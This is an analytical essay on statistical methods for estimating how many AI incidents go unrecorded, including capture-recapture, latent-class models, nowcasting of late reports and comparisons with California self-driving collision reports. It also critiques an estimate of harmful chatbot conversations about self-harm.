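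Correct matching means recognising when two records describe the same incident. Allmendinger and colleagues first joined records that shared an article link or an AIID identifier. They then grouped records with similar wording and nearby dates, and used a language model to identify those that described the same incident. They instructed the model to keep records separate in doubtful cases, because a wrong merge erases an incident while a missed merge only leaves a duplicate. This rule is sensible for a catalogue, but it biases capture-recapture estimates upwards. If an analyst overlooked 40 of the 200 shared incidents above, her estimate would rise from 4,000 to 5,000. The duplicate and composite entries in the databases make such errors likely. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested the method on AI agents' logs where the true count was known, and found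 that it could fail with no sign in its output when matching was inexact or when the chance of losing a record depended on the action.

Lists are independent if an incident's presence on one doesn't change its chance of being on the other. This assumption is hard to defend for three databases that all rely on news, because a single article can put an incident on all of them. Databases may also copy entries directly, since some records could be joined by an AIID identifier, which suggests that entries elsewhere carry AIID's numbers. Copying inflates the overlap and lowers the estimate. If AIAAIC copied every AIID entry, $m$ would equal $n_1$ and the estimated total would be the size of AIAAIC.

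Equal catchability means that every incident has the same chance of entering a given list. The six filters give strong reasons to think this is false, and assuming it anyway can cause a very large error.

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many incidents the three databases share. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) pooled 9,705 entries from all three and noted that one incident could appear in several databases, but left the duplicates in. Allmendinger and colleagues merged duplicates, leaving 9,001 incidents, of which 2,872 came from AIID and AIAAIC combined and 6,129 from AIM. These totals don't show how many incidents were in more than one database, though the data they released might. MIT's AI Incident Tracker can't serve as a fourth list, because it relabels the incidents in AIID.

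### How newsworthiness hides most incidents

Suppose that 10,000 incidents happen in a year. Of these, 2,000 are newsworthy, and each has a 0.5 chance of entering each of two lists. The other 8,000 are obscure, with a chance of only 0.01. Even if the lists work separately, so that neither affects the other for any given incident, the expected counts are

$$n_1 = n_2 = 2{,}000 \times 0.5 + 8{,}000 \times 0.01 = 1{,}080,$$

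$$m = 2{,}000 \times 0.5^2 + 8{,}000 \times 0.01^2 = 500.8.$$

The estimated total is $1{,}080^2/500.8 \approx 2{,}330$. This is a fair estimate of the number of newsworthy incidents, but it is less than a quarter of the true total. Both lists look fairly complete because about half of each appears on the other.

The general formula shows where the error comes from. If an incident has probability $p_1$ of entering the first list and $p_2$ of entering the second, and a bar denotes the average over all incidents, then for large numbers

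$$\hat N \approx N \times \frac{\bar p_1\,\bar p_2}{\overline{p_1 p_2}}.$$

The estimate is too low when the same incidents are easy for both lists to catch, because the lists then overlap more than independent lists would, and too high when the lists favour different incidents. Mengesha and colleagues describe AIID and AIM as complementary, so some of the error may be upward, but both databases depend on journalists noticing an incident, which would tend to lower the estimate.

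If $p_2$ is the same for every incident, it cancels out of the formula, and the estimate is right however much $p_1$ varies. Suppose the second list included each of the 10,000 incidents with probability 0.1, whether or not it was newsworthy. The list would have 1,000 incidents, 108 of them also on the first list, and the estimate would be $1{,}080 \times 1{,}000/108 = 10{,}000$. Adding one list whose coverage doesn't depend on newsworthiness therefore improves the estimate more than adding several whose coverage does.

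Estimating the two kinds of incident separately is hard in practice because the lists would share so few obscure incidents. Each list would contain about 80 of them, with an expected overlap of 0.8. There is a 45% chance that the lists would share none, in which case the formula would divide by zero. One shared incident would give an estimate of 6,400 obscure incidents, and two would give 3,200.

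Despite these difficulties, the political scientists Cullen Hendrix and Idean Salehyan applied the method in 2015 to news-agency reports of conflict in Africa. Two agencies can check each other's coverage of a riot in a capital city, but both may miss a killing in a village that no reporter can reach. A comparison of AI incident databases would have the same problem.

### Log-linear models for three or more lists

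A third list lets us relax the independence assumption. Write $n_{110}$ for the number of incidents on the first two lists but not the third, and so on. Three lists give seven such counts, from which we estimate the eighth, $n_{000}$, the number of incidents on none of them. In a log-linear model, the logarithm of each expected count is the sum of a baseline, a term for each list and a term for each pair of lists. The pair terms allow an incident on AIID, for example, to be more likely than others to appear on AIM.

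That makes seven terms for seven counts, so the model fits perfectly. Extending it to the eighth count gives

$$\hat n_{000} = \frac{n_{111}\,n_{100}\,n_{010}\,n_{001}}{n_{110}\,n_{101}\,n_{011}}.$$

The estimate depends on leaving out a term for the interaction among all three lists. Leaving it out means assuming that the association between any two lists is the same for incidents on the third list as for incidents missing from it.

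Suppose a third list in the invented case has the same probabilities as the other two. On average, 250 incidents are on all three lists, about 251 are on each pair of lists but not the third, and about 328 are on each list alone. The formula then gives an estimate of 561 incidents on none of the lists, for a total of about 2,550. Adding the third list raises the estimated total by only 220, which leaves it about 7,450 too low.

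The assumption about associations is badly wrong here. Among incidents on the third list, which are nearly all newsworthy, being on the first list multiplies the odds of being on the second by 1.3. Among the other incidents, it multiplies the odds by almost 19, because being on the first list is a strong sign that an incident is newsworthy. The analyst can't discover this, because the second figure depends on $n_{000}$, the number of incidents that all three lists missed.

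Analysts often also drop some of the pair terms to make the estimate less variable. The recorded counts can at least provide evidence against those simplifications. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) warns that wrongly dropping terms can bias the estimated total by any amount, and recommends keeping all the terms the data can support.

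### Latent classes and EM

A latent-class model deals with unequal catchability directly. It assumes that incidents belong to a few hidden classes, such as newsworthy and obscure, and that the lists are independent within each class. Let $\nu_j$ be the share of incidents in class $j$ and $q_{jk}$ the chance that an incident of that class enters list $k$. The probability of a pattern $h$, where $h_k$ is 1 if the incident is on list $k$ and 0 if not, is

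$$\pi_h = \sum_j \nu_j \prod_k q_{jk}^{h_k}(1-q_{jk})^{1-h_k}.$$

EM suits this model because two things are missing: the class of each recorded incident and the incidents on no list.

1. The E-step uses the current guesses to divide the incidents with each pattern between the classes. An incident on all three lists, for example, would count almost entirely as newsworthy. The E-step also estimates the number on no list as $n\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)$, where $n$ is the number recorded and $\pi_0$ the probability of being on none, and divides those incidents between the classes too.
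2. The M-step recalculates each class's share of all incidents, and the proportion of each class on each list.

With two classes and three lists, EM again reaches the flat ridge, because the model has seven parameters but the seven counts, as shares of the recorded incidents, give only six independent numbers. Each row below gives the same predicted counts for the invented case, apart from rounding in the table.

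| Easier to catch | Chance per list | Harder to catch | Chance per list | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,957 | 50.4% | 1,896 | 5% | 3,850 |
| 2,000 | 50% | 8,000 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 2,009 | 49.9% | 77,138 | 0.1% | 79,150 |

If EM starts from any of these rows, it stays there.

Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prove that a model with $J$ classes is identified only if there are at least $2J$ lists. AIID, AIM and AIAAIC would therefore support only one class, so the model would again have to assume independence and equal catchability. A fourth list would make two classes identifiable in principle, but it might help little in practice. If it had the same probabilities as the others, the expected number of incidents on all four lists would be 125.8, 125.0 or 124.8 for the three rows of the table. None of the other counts would differ by as much as one incident across the three rows either.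 Chance variation would hide these differences, even though the totals range from 3,850 to 79,150.

### Link's proof and the identifying assumption

The three rows illustrate a general result. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) showed that reasonable models of unequal catchability can predict almost the same observations from populations of very different sizes. Even very large samples may not distinguish between the models.

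Suppose all the lists have the same chance $p$ of including a given incident, where $p$ can differ between incidents. With three lists, the expected number of incidents on all three is the sum of $p^3$ over all incidents. The expected number on the first two but not the third is the sum of $p^2$ minus the sum of $p^3$. Every other expected count of recorded incidents is also a combination of the sums of $p$, $p^2$ and $p^3$, so two populations with the same three sums give the same expected counts, whatever their sizes. In all three rows of the table, these sums are 1,080, 500.8 and 250.008. Each additional list adds the sum of a higher power of $p$ that must also match, but for any fixed number of lists, different populations can still match on every sum.

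*Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) argues that individuals with a low but positive chance of being caught cause the same trouble as those with no chance. This answers the common defence that capture-recapture only claims to count the observable part of a population, which excludes anything that can't be caught. In one example, researchers try to catch animals on six occasions, and every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught at least once. Two different distributions of catchability predict exactly the same data, but for every 100 animals seen, one implies 22 unseen and the other 15. In a second example, with five occasions, two standard families of distributions predict nearly indistinguishable data but imply 83 and 156 unseen animals.

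Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, gave a criterion for when the total is identified within a chosen family of distributions for catchability. Link replied that the problem reappears between families, as Mao (2008) recounts in *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes*. An analyst who knows which family catchability follows can estimate the total, but nobody knows the right family for AI incidents, and two families may fit equally well yet give different totals.

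Farcomeni and Tardella (2009), in *Identifiability of Population Size from Capture-Recapture Data with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities*, argued that using the complete likelihood can overcome the problem. This includes the probability of recording as many incidents as were actually recorded, which Link's version leaves out. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues accept that the total is then formally identifiable, but consider this misleading. The added part of the likelihood again has one count and two unknowns, and without further assumptions it is highest when no incidents are missing.

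They conclude that analysts should state the assumption connecting recorded to unrecorded cases, and use their knowledge of how the lists were made to defend it. Their example is civilian deaths in the Kosovo war of 1999. Four lists together named 4,400 victims. Three of the lists came from refugee interviews by the American Bar Association, Human Rights Watch and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, and the fourth came from exhumation reports.

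| Assumption | Estimated deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| No interaction among all four lists | 16,941 | 5,304 to 28,579 |
| American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch lists independent | 9,691 | 8,074 to 11,308 |

Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prefer the second assumption, because the two organisations interviewed people in similar places and made no overt effort to seek out or avoid each other's witnesses. The first assumption concerns ratios of odds ratios, which are hard to relate to anything the interviewers did. The second assumption might still be somewhat wrong. If being on the Human Rights Watch list raised the odds of being on the other list by about 40%, the estimate would be 12,942.

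They say nobody should produce an estimate if no assumption can be defended. That seems right for AIID, AIM and AIAAIC. There is a good argument that their coverage is positively related, so the two-list formula probably gives too low a total, but no comparable argument for how strong the relationship is.

### Repeat reports of the same incident

Another approach needs only one list, if that list keeps repeat reports. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) developed it for problems that residents report to their city government, such as fallen trees. A neighbourhood with few reports might have few fallen trees or residents who seldom report them. Liu and colleagues prove that these two explanations can't be told apart if the city discards repeat reports.

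The first report shows that the problem exists, and the later ones show how often people report a problem of that kind. For each problem $i$, let $s_i$ be the time of the first report, $e_i$ the end of the counting period, such as when an inspector arrives, and $M_i$ the number of reports between them. If reports arrive at random at a constant rate, the estimated rate is

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\sum_i M_i}{\sum_i (e_i - s_i)}.$$

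Suppose 100 fallen trees each wait ten days for an inspector after the first report, and residents make 50 further reports in that time. The rate is 50 reports in 1,000 tree-days, or 0.05 per tree per day, so the average wait for a first report would be 20 days. If an unreported tree typically lay for 30 days before somebody cleared it, about $e^{-0.05 \times 30} = 22\%$ of trees would never be reported.

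Liu and colleagues analysed more than 220,000 requests about street trees in New York. They found that, after allowing for the type of problem, residents of downtown Manhattan reported problems at about three times the rate of residents of Queens. The city's parks department supplied anonymised caller details, which let the researchers remove repeat reports by the same person.

AIID also groups reports by incident. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, counted 4,743 reports on 962 incidents in March 2025, or 4.9 per incident, with a range from 1 to 58. A crude version of the method would assume that the number of reports per incident follows a Poisson distribution and that AIID lacks only the incidents with zero reports. The average of 4.9 would then imply that AIID is missing under 1% of all incidents, or about seven, an absurdly low number.

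One reason is that AIID's reports often reflect one person's effort. Richards and colleagues found that a handful of people had each submitted hundreds of reports, and that the most active were current or former editors of the database. An editor who finds an incident may search for every article about it and add ten. Those ten reports reflect how thoroughly she searched, so they are little help in estimating the chance that someone else would have submitted the incident if she hadn't. Removing repeat submissions by the same person would help, but probably few independent repeats would remain.

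Even reports from different people are connected. A resident who reports a fallen tree has usually seen it, whereas a journalist who covers a chatbot's mistake has often read another journalist's article about it. The first article can prompt later ones, so the reporting rate after it is a poor guide to the rate before it. AIM's automatic collection avoids the problem of the diligent editor, but newspapers still copy one another. AI incidents also lack an obvious end point like an inspector's visit.

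### Lists that depend less on the news

A better second list would come from people who record incidents for reasons unrelated to publicity. Court records could work for some harms. When a judge sanctions a lawyer for citing cases that a chatbot invented, the order exists whether or not a newspaper covers it. The share of these orders that also appear in AIID would be a reasonable estimate of its coverage of sanctioned lawyers, but not of lawyers whose fake citations went unnoticed. Lawsuits over deaths blamed on chatbots are less suitable, because press coverage of one case can lead other families to sue, and journalists find stories by reading new court filings.

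Regulators' files vary in the same way. If the law makes companies report every incident of a certain kind, publicity should have little effect on what the file contains, but if inspectors open cases after reading the news, the file is close to another news database. Lists of technical disclosures have their own biases. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) draws on public disclosures of failures by AI agents. Its largest block of sources comes from a single research site, and companies with well-developed disclosure programmes are more visible in it.

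Two studies in 2026 found that company filings hardly ever mention particular AI incidents, even though US-listed companies have to tell investors about important risks and can face legal liability for misleading statements. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, linked 307 AIID incidents to 21 companies and read what each company filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in the 12 months after each incident. Only four incidents (1.3%) were identifiable in the filings. For another three, a company disclosed a legal consequence without identifying the incident. For 278 of the 307, the filings included general language about AI risks.

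Allmendinger and colleagues found much the same in a larger sample from all three databases. Companies reported 33 (1.7%) of the 1,901 incidents that fell between two of their filings. Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company had disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation.

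These percentages measure the share of database incidents that appear in the filings. Capture-recapture also needs the reverse search, which starts from all the incidents in the filings and counts how many are in the database. If Chincholikar and Chawla's four matches were the overlap and the filings contained $n_2$ incidents, the estimated total would be $307 \times n_2/4$, or about 77 incidents for every one in the filings. Because the overlap is small, the 95% interval for the 1.3% runs from 0.4% to 3.3%, and the multiplier could be anywhere from about 30 to 250. Allmendinger and colleagues have done some of the work for a reverse search, since they coded whether passages about AI described a possible harm, a harm that happened elsewhere, or a harm the company had experienced.

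The estimate would probably still be too low, because incidents that appear in filings are also likely to appear in the news. Chincholikar and Chawla found that substantive disclosures mostly concerned large financial effects or formal legal action, including reported impacts of about \$304 million at the property company Zillow and \$478 million at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary. A failure that drew little attention and cost the company little money would be missing from both sources.

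The total would also cover only listed companies. Of Allmendinger and colleagues' 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI was unregistered, and they linked it to more incidents than any registered company except Google's parent, Alphabet.

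## Late reports and reporting rates that change over time

Some of the incidents missing from a database today will be added later. A chatbot may harm someone in November, but the first article may not appear until the family sues in spring. Late reports make recent months seem to have had fewer incidents than they did. Analysts can estimate the number of reports still to come far more reliably than the number of incidents that will never appear.

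### Nowcasting

Epidemiologists face the same delay during an outbreak and correct for it with nowcasting. The delay causes right truncation, which means that on any given day the records include only the cases whose delay was short enough for a report to have arrived.

Of the incidents that eventually reach the database, let $F(d)$ be the share that do so within $d$ months. If $n$ incidents from a given month are on record $d$ months later, the estimated final count is

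$$\hat n_{\text{final}} = \frac{n}{F(d)}.$$

The table shows an invented database at the end of May. In this example, no report takes longer than two months.

| Month of incident | Recorded same month | One month later | Two months later | On record so far | $F$ | Estimated final count |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| January | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| February | 60 | 36 | 24 | 120 | 1.0 | 120 |
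| March | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| April | 60 | 36 | ? | 96 | 0.8 | 120 |
| May | 70 | ? | ? | 70 | 0.5 | 140 |

The raw counts fall from 100 in March to 70 in May, but the estimated final counts rise from 100 to 140. The May estimate is also the least certain, because doubling a count of 70 doubles its random error, to a standard error of about 17.

Estimating $F$ by pooling all the records overstates how fast reports arrive, because the slow ones from April and May are still missing. In the pooled records, 290 of the 486 incidents (60%) were reported in the same month. EM treats the three question marks as missing data. The E-step fills them in using the current delay shares, and the M-step recalculates the shares from the filled table. Starting with the pooled shares gives an initial estimate of 117 for May, which rises to 132 after one round and 137 after two, then settles at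 140. Any other starting shares that give every delay a nonzero probability lead to the same answer.

EM works here because the older months show how many slow reports eventually arrive. Anyone can also check the result by waiting, because the count for May should be close to 140 by the end of July. When too few past records exist, the delays can come from external data, as in MERMAID, an EM method for epidemics that Slater and Bebeziqi describe.

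The method assumes that delays stay the same. Suppose the editors worked faster in May and entered 70% of that month's incidents by the end of the month instead of 50%. The 70 records would then imply a final total of 100, and the nowcast of 140 would show a 40% rise that did not happen.

The May estimate of 140 also covers only incidents that eventually get reported. If only one incident in twenty ever reaches the database, 2,800 happened that month. The table would look the same, because losing the same share of incidents from every cell doesn't change the pattern of delays.

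### How late AI incident reports are

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, applied nowcasting to AIID. They measured the delay from incident date to report date and excluded records with negative delays or delays over five years, which together typically made up 8–13% of the total.

For 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents between 2014 and early 2025, the mean reporting delay was 170 days. The curve fitted to these delays has a median of only about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports must account for much of the mean. For deepfake incidents after 2021, the median delay was one day and the mean was 17, and 97.7% surfaced within four months. The researchers therefore scaled up the deepfake counts for the last four months, by as much as five times in the latest month. That limit looks too high, because if half of all incidents surface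 within a day, about half of a month's incidents should be on record when the month ends, and the count should need little more than doubling.

These delays may not be the ones needed to nowcast incident counts, which depend only on the first report of each incident. The 75 vehicle incidents had 565 reports in total, and a retrospective article about a famous crash has a long delay even if the crash entered the database years earlier.

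AIID can also add an article long after it was published. When Atherton searched old Kosovo newspapers for reports of manipulated election videos, he may have found articles published the day after a video appeared. The delay would be one day if measured by the article's date, even though the database had lacked the incident for months.

The assumption of stable delays is doubtful too. Deepfake incidents from before 2019 were often reported several years late, because people discovered them in retrospect. Reporting has probably become faster, but right truncation exaggerates the change. An incident from 2024 that comes to light in 2029 will have a five-year delay, but it is missing from the current average. Abraham and colleagues recommend that future models let the delays vary over time.

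How an analyst dates incidents can reverse a trend. When Abraham and colleagues dated the vehicle incidents by when they happened, the expected number rose by about 44% every 37 months. Their analysis by report date had shown a decline.

A simpler precaution is to wait before analysing the data. Mengesha and colleagues leave three months between the end of their study period and their analysis. That should be long enough to include nearly all deepfake incidents that will ever be reported. However, about a quarter of vehicle reports take longer than three months, according to the curve fitted to the vehicle delays.

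### When a constant bias cancels out

Someone who only wants to know whether incidents are increasing may not need to count the unreported ones. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more robust than totals, because stable biases cancel when an analyst compares two periods using a fixed measurement protocol. With $\lambda$ for the true number of incidents, $\pi$ for the reporting probability and $n$ for the number of records, the expected change is

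$$\frac{n_2}{n_1} = \frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1} \times \frac{\pi_2}{\pi_1}.$$

If $\pi$ is the same in both periods, it drops out, so the analyst doesn't need to know its value. This is useful because nobody knows the value for AI incidents. But small changes in $\pi$ matter a great deal.

Suppose reports rise from 100 one year to 150 the next. If the reporting probability is 10% in both years, true incidents rise by half, from 1,000 to 1,500. If the probability falls from 10% to 7.5%, true incidents double to 2,000. If it rises to 15%, they stay at 1,000. The distortion depends only on the proportional change in the reporting probability, so a fall from 1% to 0.75% would distort the trend as much as a fall from 10% to 7.5%.

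A fixed protocol controls only what the analyst does, so it doesn't guarantee a constant $\pi$. Mengesha and colleagues had this problem when they tried to measure AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. They used the telecoms company Verizon's annual data breach reports, which draw on cases from police, insurers and forensic firms. From one report to the next, recorded breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50, while those across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The researchers attributed the fall mainly to noise and to changes in who contributed data, and declined to say whether the true number had risen or fallen.

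The overall reporting probability can also change when the mix of incidents changes, even if the probability for each kind stays fixed. In the earlier six-filter example, kinds A and B had reporting probabilities of about 0.53 and 0.047, so 1,000 incidents of each produced 578 records. If the next year has 500 incidents of kind A and 2,000 of kind B, the database gains only about 359 records. Records fall by 38% even though true incidents rise by 25% and no filter changes. Something similar could happen if carmakers fixed their most visible failures while lenders adopted more automated scoring.

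### Why the reporting rate may be drifting

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, describes two opposing effects on the number of records in AIID. More public interest in AI brings in more reports, so records can rise along with use even if the systems are no more harmful. But as AI becomes routine, each incident attracts less coverage. For example, the first lawyer to file cases invented by a chatbot made international news, but the hundredth may not be covered even locally. Trout and colleagues suspect that the loss of coverage "heavily dominates", but they have no measurement of it.

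Their suspicion weakens one of their own findings. They combined AIID records, lawsuits and company disclosures into an index of incidents and compared it with an index of AI use. From 2023 to 2025 the incident index grew about 3.8-fold and the use index about 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by roughly 80%. If the reporting probability had halved across all the sources, the true fall would have been about 61%. The reporting probability would have had to drop to a fifth of its original value to explain the whole decline. A moderate drop in reporting would therefore shrink the improvement but not reverse it, assuming the two indices measure what they are supposed to.

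The numbers in company disclosures can rise over time because a company that spends more on detecting misuse will find more of it. OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold. Users may have broken the rules only slightly less often per message, or they may have done so much less often while OpenAI got better at catching them. Policy changes can affect the figures even more. In 2024 OpenAI removed shared chat links in bulk when it dropped a feature that made them discoverable. Trout and colleagues excluded this action, which would have made up more than 80% of the moderation measures OpenAI took on its own initiative that year.

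New disclosure rules could cause a sudden jump in recorded incidents without any change in harm. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found duties to report AI incidents only in the EU and California, with New York's to follow in 2027. The two American laws cover a handful of frontier developers and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events. Because these reports can stay unpublished, the immediate effect on public databases should be small. A future law that required publication could cause such a jump in the month it took effect.

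A new category in an official form can have a similar effect. The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was the first with a section on AI, and it counted about 4,400 investment-fraud complaints that mentioned AI. An analyst who treated the missing earlier figures as zeros would conclude that AI investment fraud began in 2025.

### Adjusting for media attention

If attention affects reporting, an analyst could try to measure it and subtract its effect. Abraham and colleagues did this for 296 deepfake incidents that AIID recorded between March 2017 and September 2025. Their model of the expected number of incidents in month $t$, written $\mu_t$, is

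$$\log\mu_t = \alpha + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 t^2 + \beta_3 M_t + \log E_t.$$

Here $M_t$ measures worldwide Google searches for "deepfake", and $E_t$ is exposure. Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers estimated exposure from the stars given to eight deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, halving each star's weight every 24 months. They interpreted the difference between the actual and predicted counts as excess risk.

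A one-standard-deviation increase in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, but the estimate is very uncertain ($p = 0.121$). Its standard error implies a 95% interval from about 15% fewer incidents to about four times as many, so the data are compatible with attention having no effect.

After the adjustment, the researchers found a lasting rise in risk from March 2022, whereas the raw counts did not surge until 2023. The rise persisted when they changed the main settings, but using different half-lives for the GitHub stars moved its start to September 2021 or February 2022. The exposure measure also strongly affects the most recent results. From February to September 2025, AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate in the study, yet the adjusted risk was close to its historical average because the programs had gained so many stars. Stars record developers'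 interest in a program, and people can use a program for fraud without starring it. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had really become less risky relative to their availability.

A more basic problem is that harm can cause attention. In January 2024, global interest in deepfakes jumped because fake explicit images of Taylor Swift spread online. In a case like this, subtracting the effect of attention could remove part of the harm that the analyst wanted to measure.

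Suppose reports double from 10 to 20 a month, and searches double too. Perhaps incidents doubled from 100 to 200, people searched because of them, and the reporting probability stayed at 10%. Or perhaps there were 100 incidents in both months, and the extra attention raised the reporting probability from 10% to 20%. The reports and searches are identical in the two cases. An adjustment that attributes the extra reports to attention would be correct in the second case but would miss the increase in incidents in the first.

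To tell these cases apart, an analyst would need a period when attention rose for a reason unrelated to the number of deepfakes, such as the release of a popular film about them. If reports rose after the film came out and the number of deepfakes did not, the increase would show how much attention alone adds. Google search volume combines this kind of attention with attention that rises because deepfakes do. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that no adjustment can fully separate the spread of deepfakes from people's greater vigilance in looking for them.

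### Constant under-reporting and the timing of incidents

Even a constant reporting probability cancels out only when the analyst compares average counts. It still distorts the relation between one week's count and the next, which matters when studying whether incidents inspire imitations.

Suppose each scam leads to an average of 0.8 copies the following week, and a database records a random 40% of all scams. An analyst who ignored the missing 60% would estimate about 0.52 copies per scam. Dividing every count by 0.4 would correct the average number of scams, but the estimate would still be about 0.52, because dividing a whole series by a constant doesn't change the correlation between successive weeks. Slater and Bebeziqi warn against this shortcut, which some studies of epidemics have used.

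The weakened correlation reveals the reporting probability only if the analyst knows how far back the influence of earlier cases reaches, as Bracher (2019), in *Comment on "Under-reported data analysis with INAR-hidden Markov chains"*, proved for a standard model of weekly counts. In this model, each case continues into the next week with probability $\alpha$, new cases arrive at random, and the records capture each current case with probability $q$. Bracher showed that the recorded series is indistinguishable from a fully reported one in which a case from $i$ weeks ago has the influence

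$$\alpha q\,[\alpha(1-q)]^{\,i-1}.$$

If a case continues from week 1 through week 3 but is recorded only in weeks 1 and 3, the data show a link between those two weeks that skips week 2. Missing records can therefore make incidents appear to depend on events further in the past than they do.

Bracher's example is human papillomavirus in the Spanish city of Girona. An earlier study estimated that about 33% of cases were reported, with $\alpha = 0.52$. The same series could also arise with complete reporting if the influence of past cases were 0.17 after one week, 0.06 after two and 0.02 after three. Any reporting probability from 33% to 100% fits equally well, so the average true number of cases could be from about 1.1 to 3.4 a week.

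Doctors may know roughly how long an infection lasts, which would narrow the range, but no one has comparable knowledge of how long one successful voice-cloning scam takes to lead to another.

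## Checking incident databases against fuller records

For a few kinds of incident, someone keeps a fuller record than the incident databases do. Comparing the two shows how much a database misses, which a model fitted only to the database cannot do. The most detailed comparison so far covers self-driving cars in California.

### California's collision reports

California requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total autonomous mileage every year. Companies face penalties if they fail to report, and they must report a collision even if no journalist hears about it. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the autonomous-vehicle incidents in AIID from January 2019 to February 2025. AIID listed 0 to 4 incidents a month, while the California reports listed 0 to 22 collisions. These exact figures should be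 read with some caution, because the paper counts 85 months in a period that spans only 74.

The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Shifting one series by a few months would improve the match if late reporting were the problem. The best shift, two months, raised the correlation only to 0.199, and no shift of up to six months in either direction produced a statistically significant correlation.

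The researchers also sorted the months of each series separately into six phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on the level and recent trend of the count. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance. This gives a kappa of 0.062, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement was unavoidable, because AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months and the phase for such months never occurs in California's series. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, or in a third of months, against roughly a fifth expected by chance.

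An algorithm that searches for abrupt changes found five in California's series and three in AIID's, and only two coincided. The clearest change that AIID missed came when the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Yet the risk level the researchers calculated from AIID was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The rise was not statistically significant, but Abraham and colleagues attribute it to the press coverage.

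AIID's counts contain very little information about when collisions happened. If a model is fitted to those counts alone, better corrections for delay or more rounds of EM cannot add that information. A good fit can also be misleading. The researchers used EM to fit a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state determines each month's count. The algorithm converged, but the model's states had shrunk onto the five values that the counts took. This made the likelihood extremely high, even though the states contained no information about risk.

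The weak correlation makes AIID a poor guide to monthly collisions, but it does not prove that AIID's coverage is biased, because small counts are noisy. Suppose California averages nine collisions a month with a standard deviation of five, and AIID captures a random 7% of them. The expected correlation is only about 0.4. If a third of AIID's incidents also come from outside California, it drops to just under 0.3. With 85 months of data, the 95% interval around the observed 0.123 runs from about −0.09 to 0.33, so random coverage of this kind could have produced the result.

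The two sources also count different events. AIID's autonomous-vehicle incidents come from several jurisdictions and include an allegation that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, which is not a collision. California's file includes minor bumps that no newspaper would cover. Self-driving cars are unusual because a few companies operate identifiable fleets under permits, so a comparison for hiring software or voice cloning might turn out better or worse.

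Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts, rather than a model, should interpret the incident reports. They read the AIID reports and identified Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023 as turning points for risk in California. That is a more sensible use of the data, but people who already know how the industry developed will find its turning points easily. A stronger test would be to have experts judge an unfamiliar technology before they see the official figures.

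The main limitation for correcting AIID is that the researchers compared monthly totals and did not match individual crashes. Looking up each of their 793 California collision reports in AIID would give the share that AIID contains, which is its reporting probability for that kind of collision.

### Chatbots and self-harm

There is no official record of harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated that there were about 4 million in 2025, while AIID had 12 matching entries. They built the estimate in four steps.

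1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and 850 million in December 2025. The researchers drew straight lines between such figures to cover the other months.
2. About 18% of those users were American, and ChatGPT received between 75% and 60% of the web traffic to the main chatbots. This implied about 34 million weekly American users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
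3. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applied to all American chatbot users, this gives about 51,000 people a week at the start of the period and 365,000 at the end. The total for 2025 was roughly 12 million conversations.
4. OpenAI had also published figures on how well its models responded. From these the researchers estimated that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This reduced the 12 million to about 4 million.

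The estimate has other weak points besides extending OpenAI's figures to every chatbot. The researchers applied the 0.15% to two years, although it comes from a single moment. It covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, so it may miss less direct requests for support. The response rates came from conversations that OpenAI described as "challenging". If ordinary conversations about self-harm go better than those, 4 million is too high.

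Dividing 12 by 4 million gives three in a million, but this is not AIID's reporting probability, because the estimate counts conversations, most of which may have led to no physical injury. Only half of AIID's 12 entries concern individual people. One death in AIID may follow months of conversations that the estimate counts again every week. A bad reply with no known consequence might not qualify for AIID even if somebody submitted it. If the ratio were the reporting probability, each recorded death would represent about 330,000 deaths, several times the number of Americans who die by suicide in a year.

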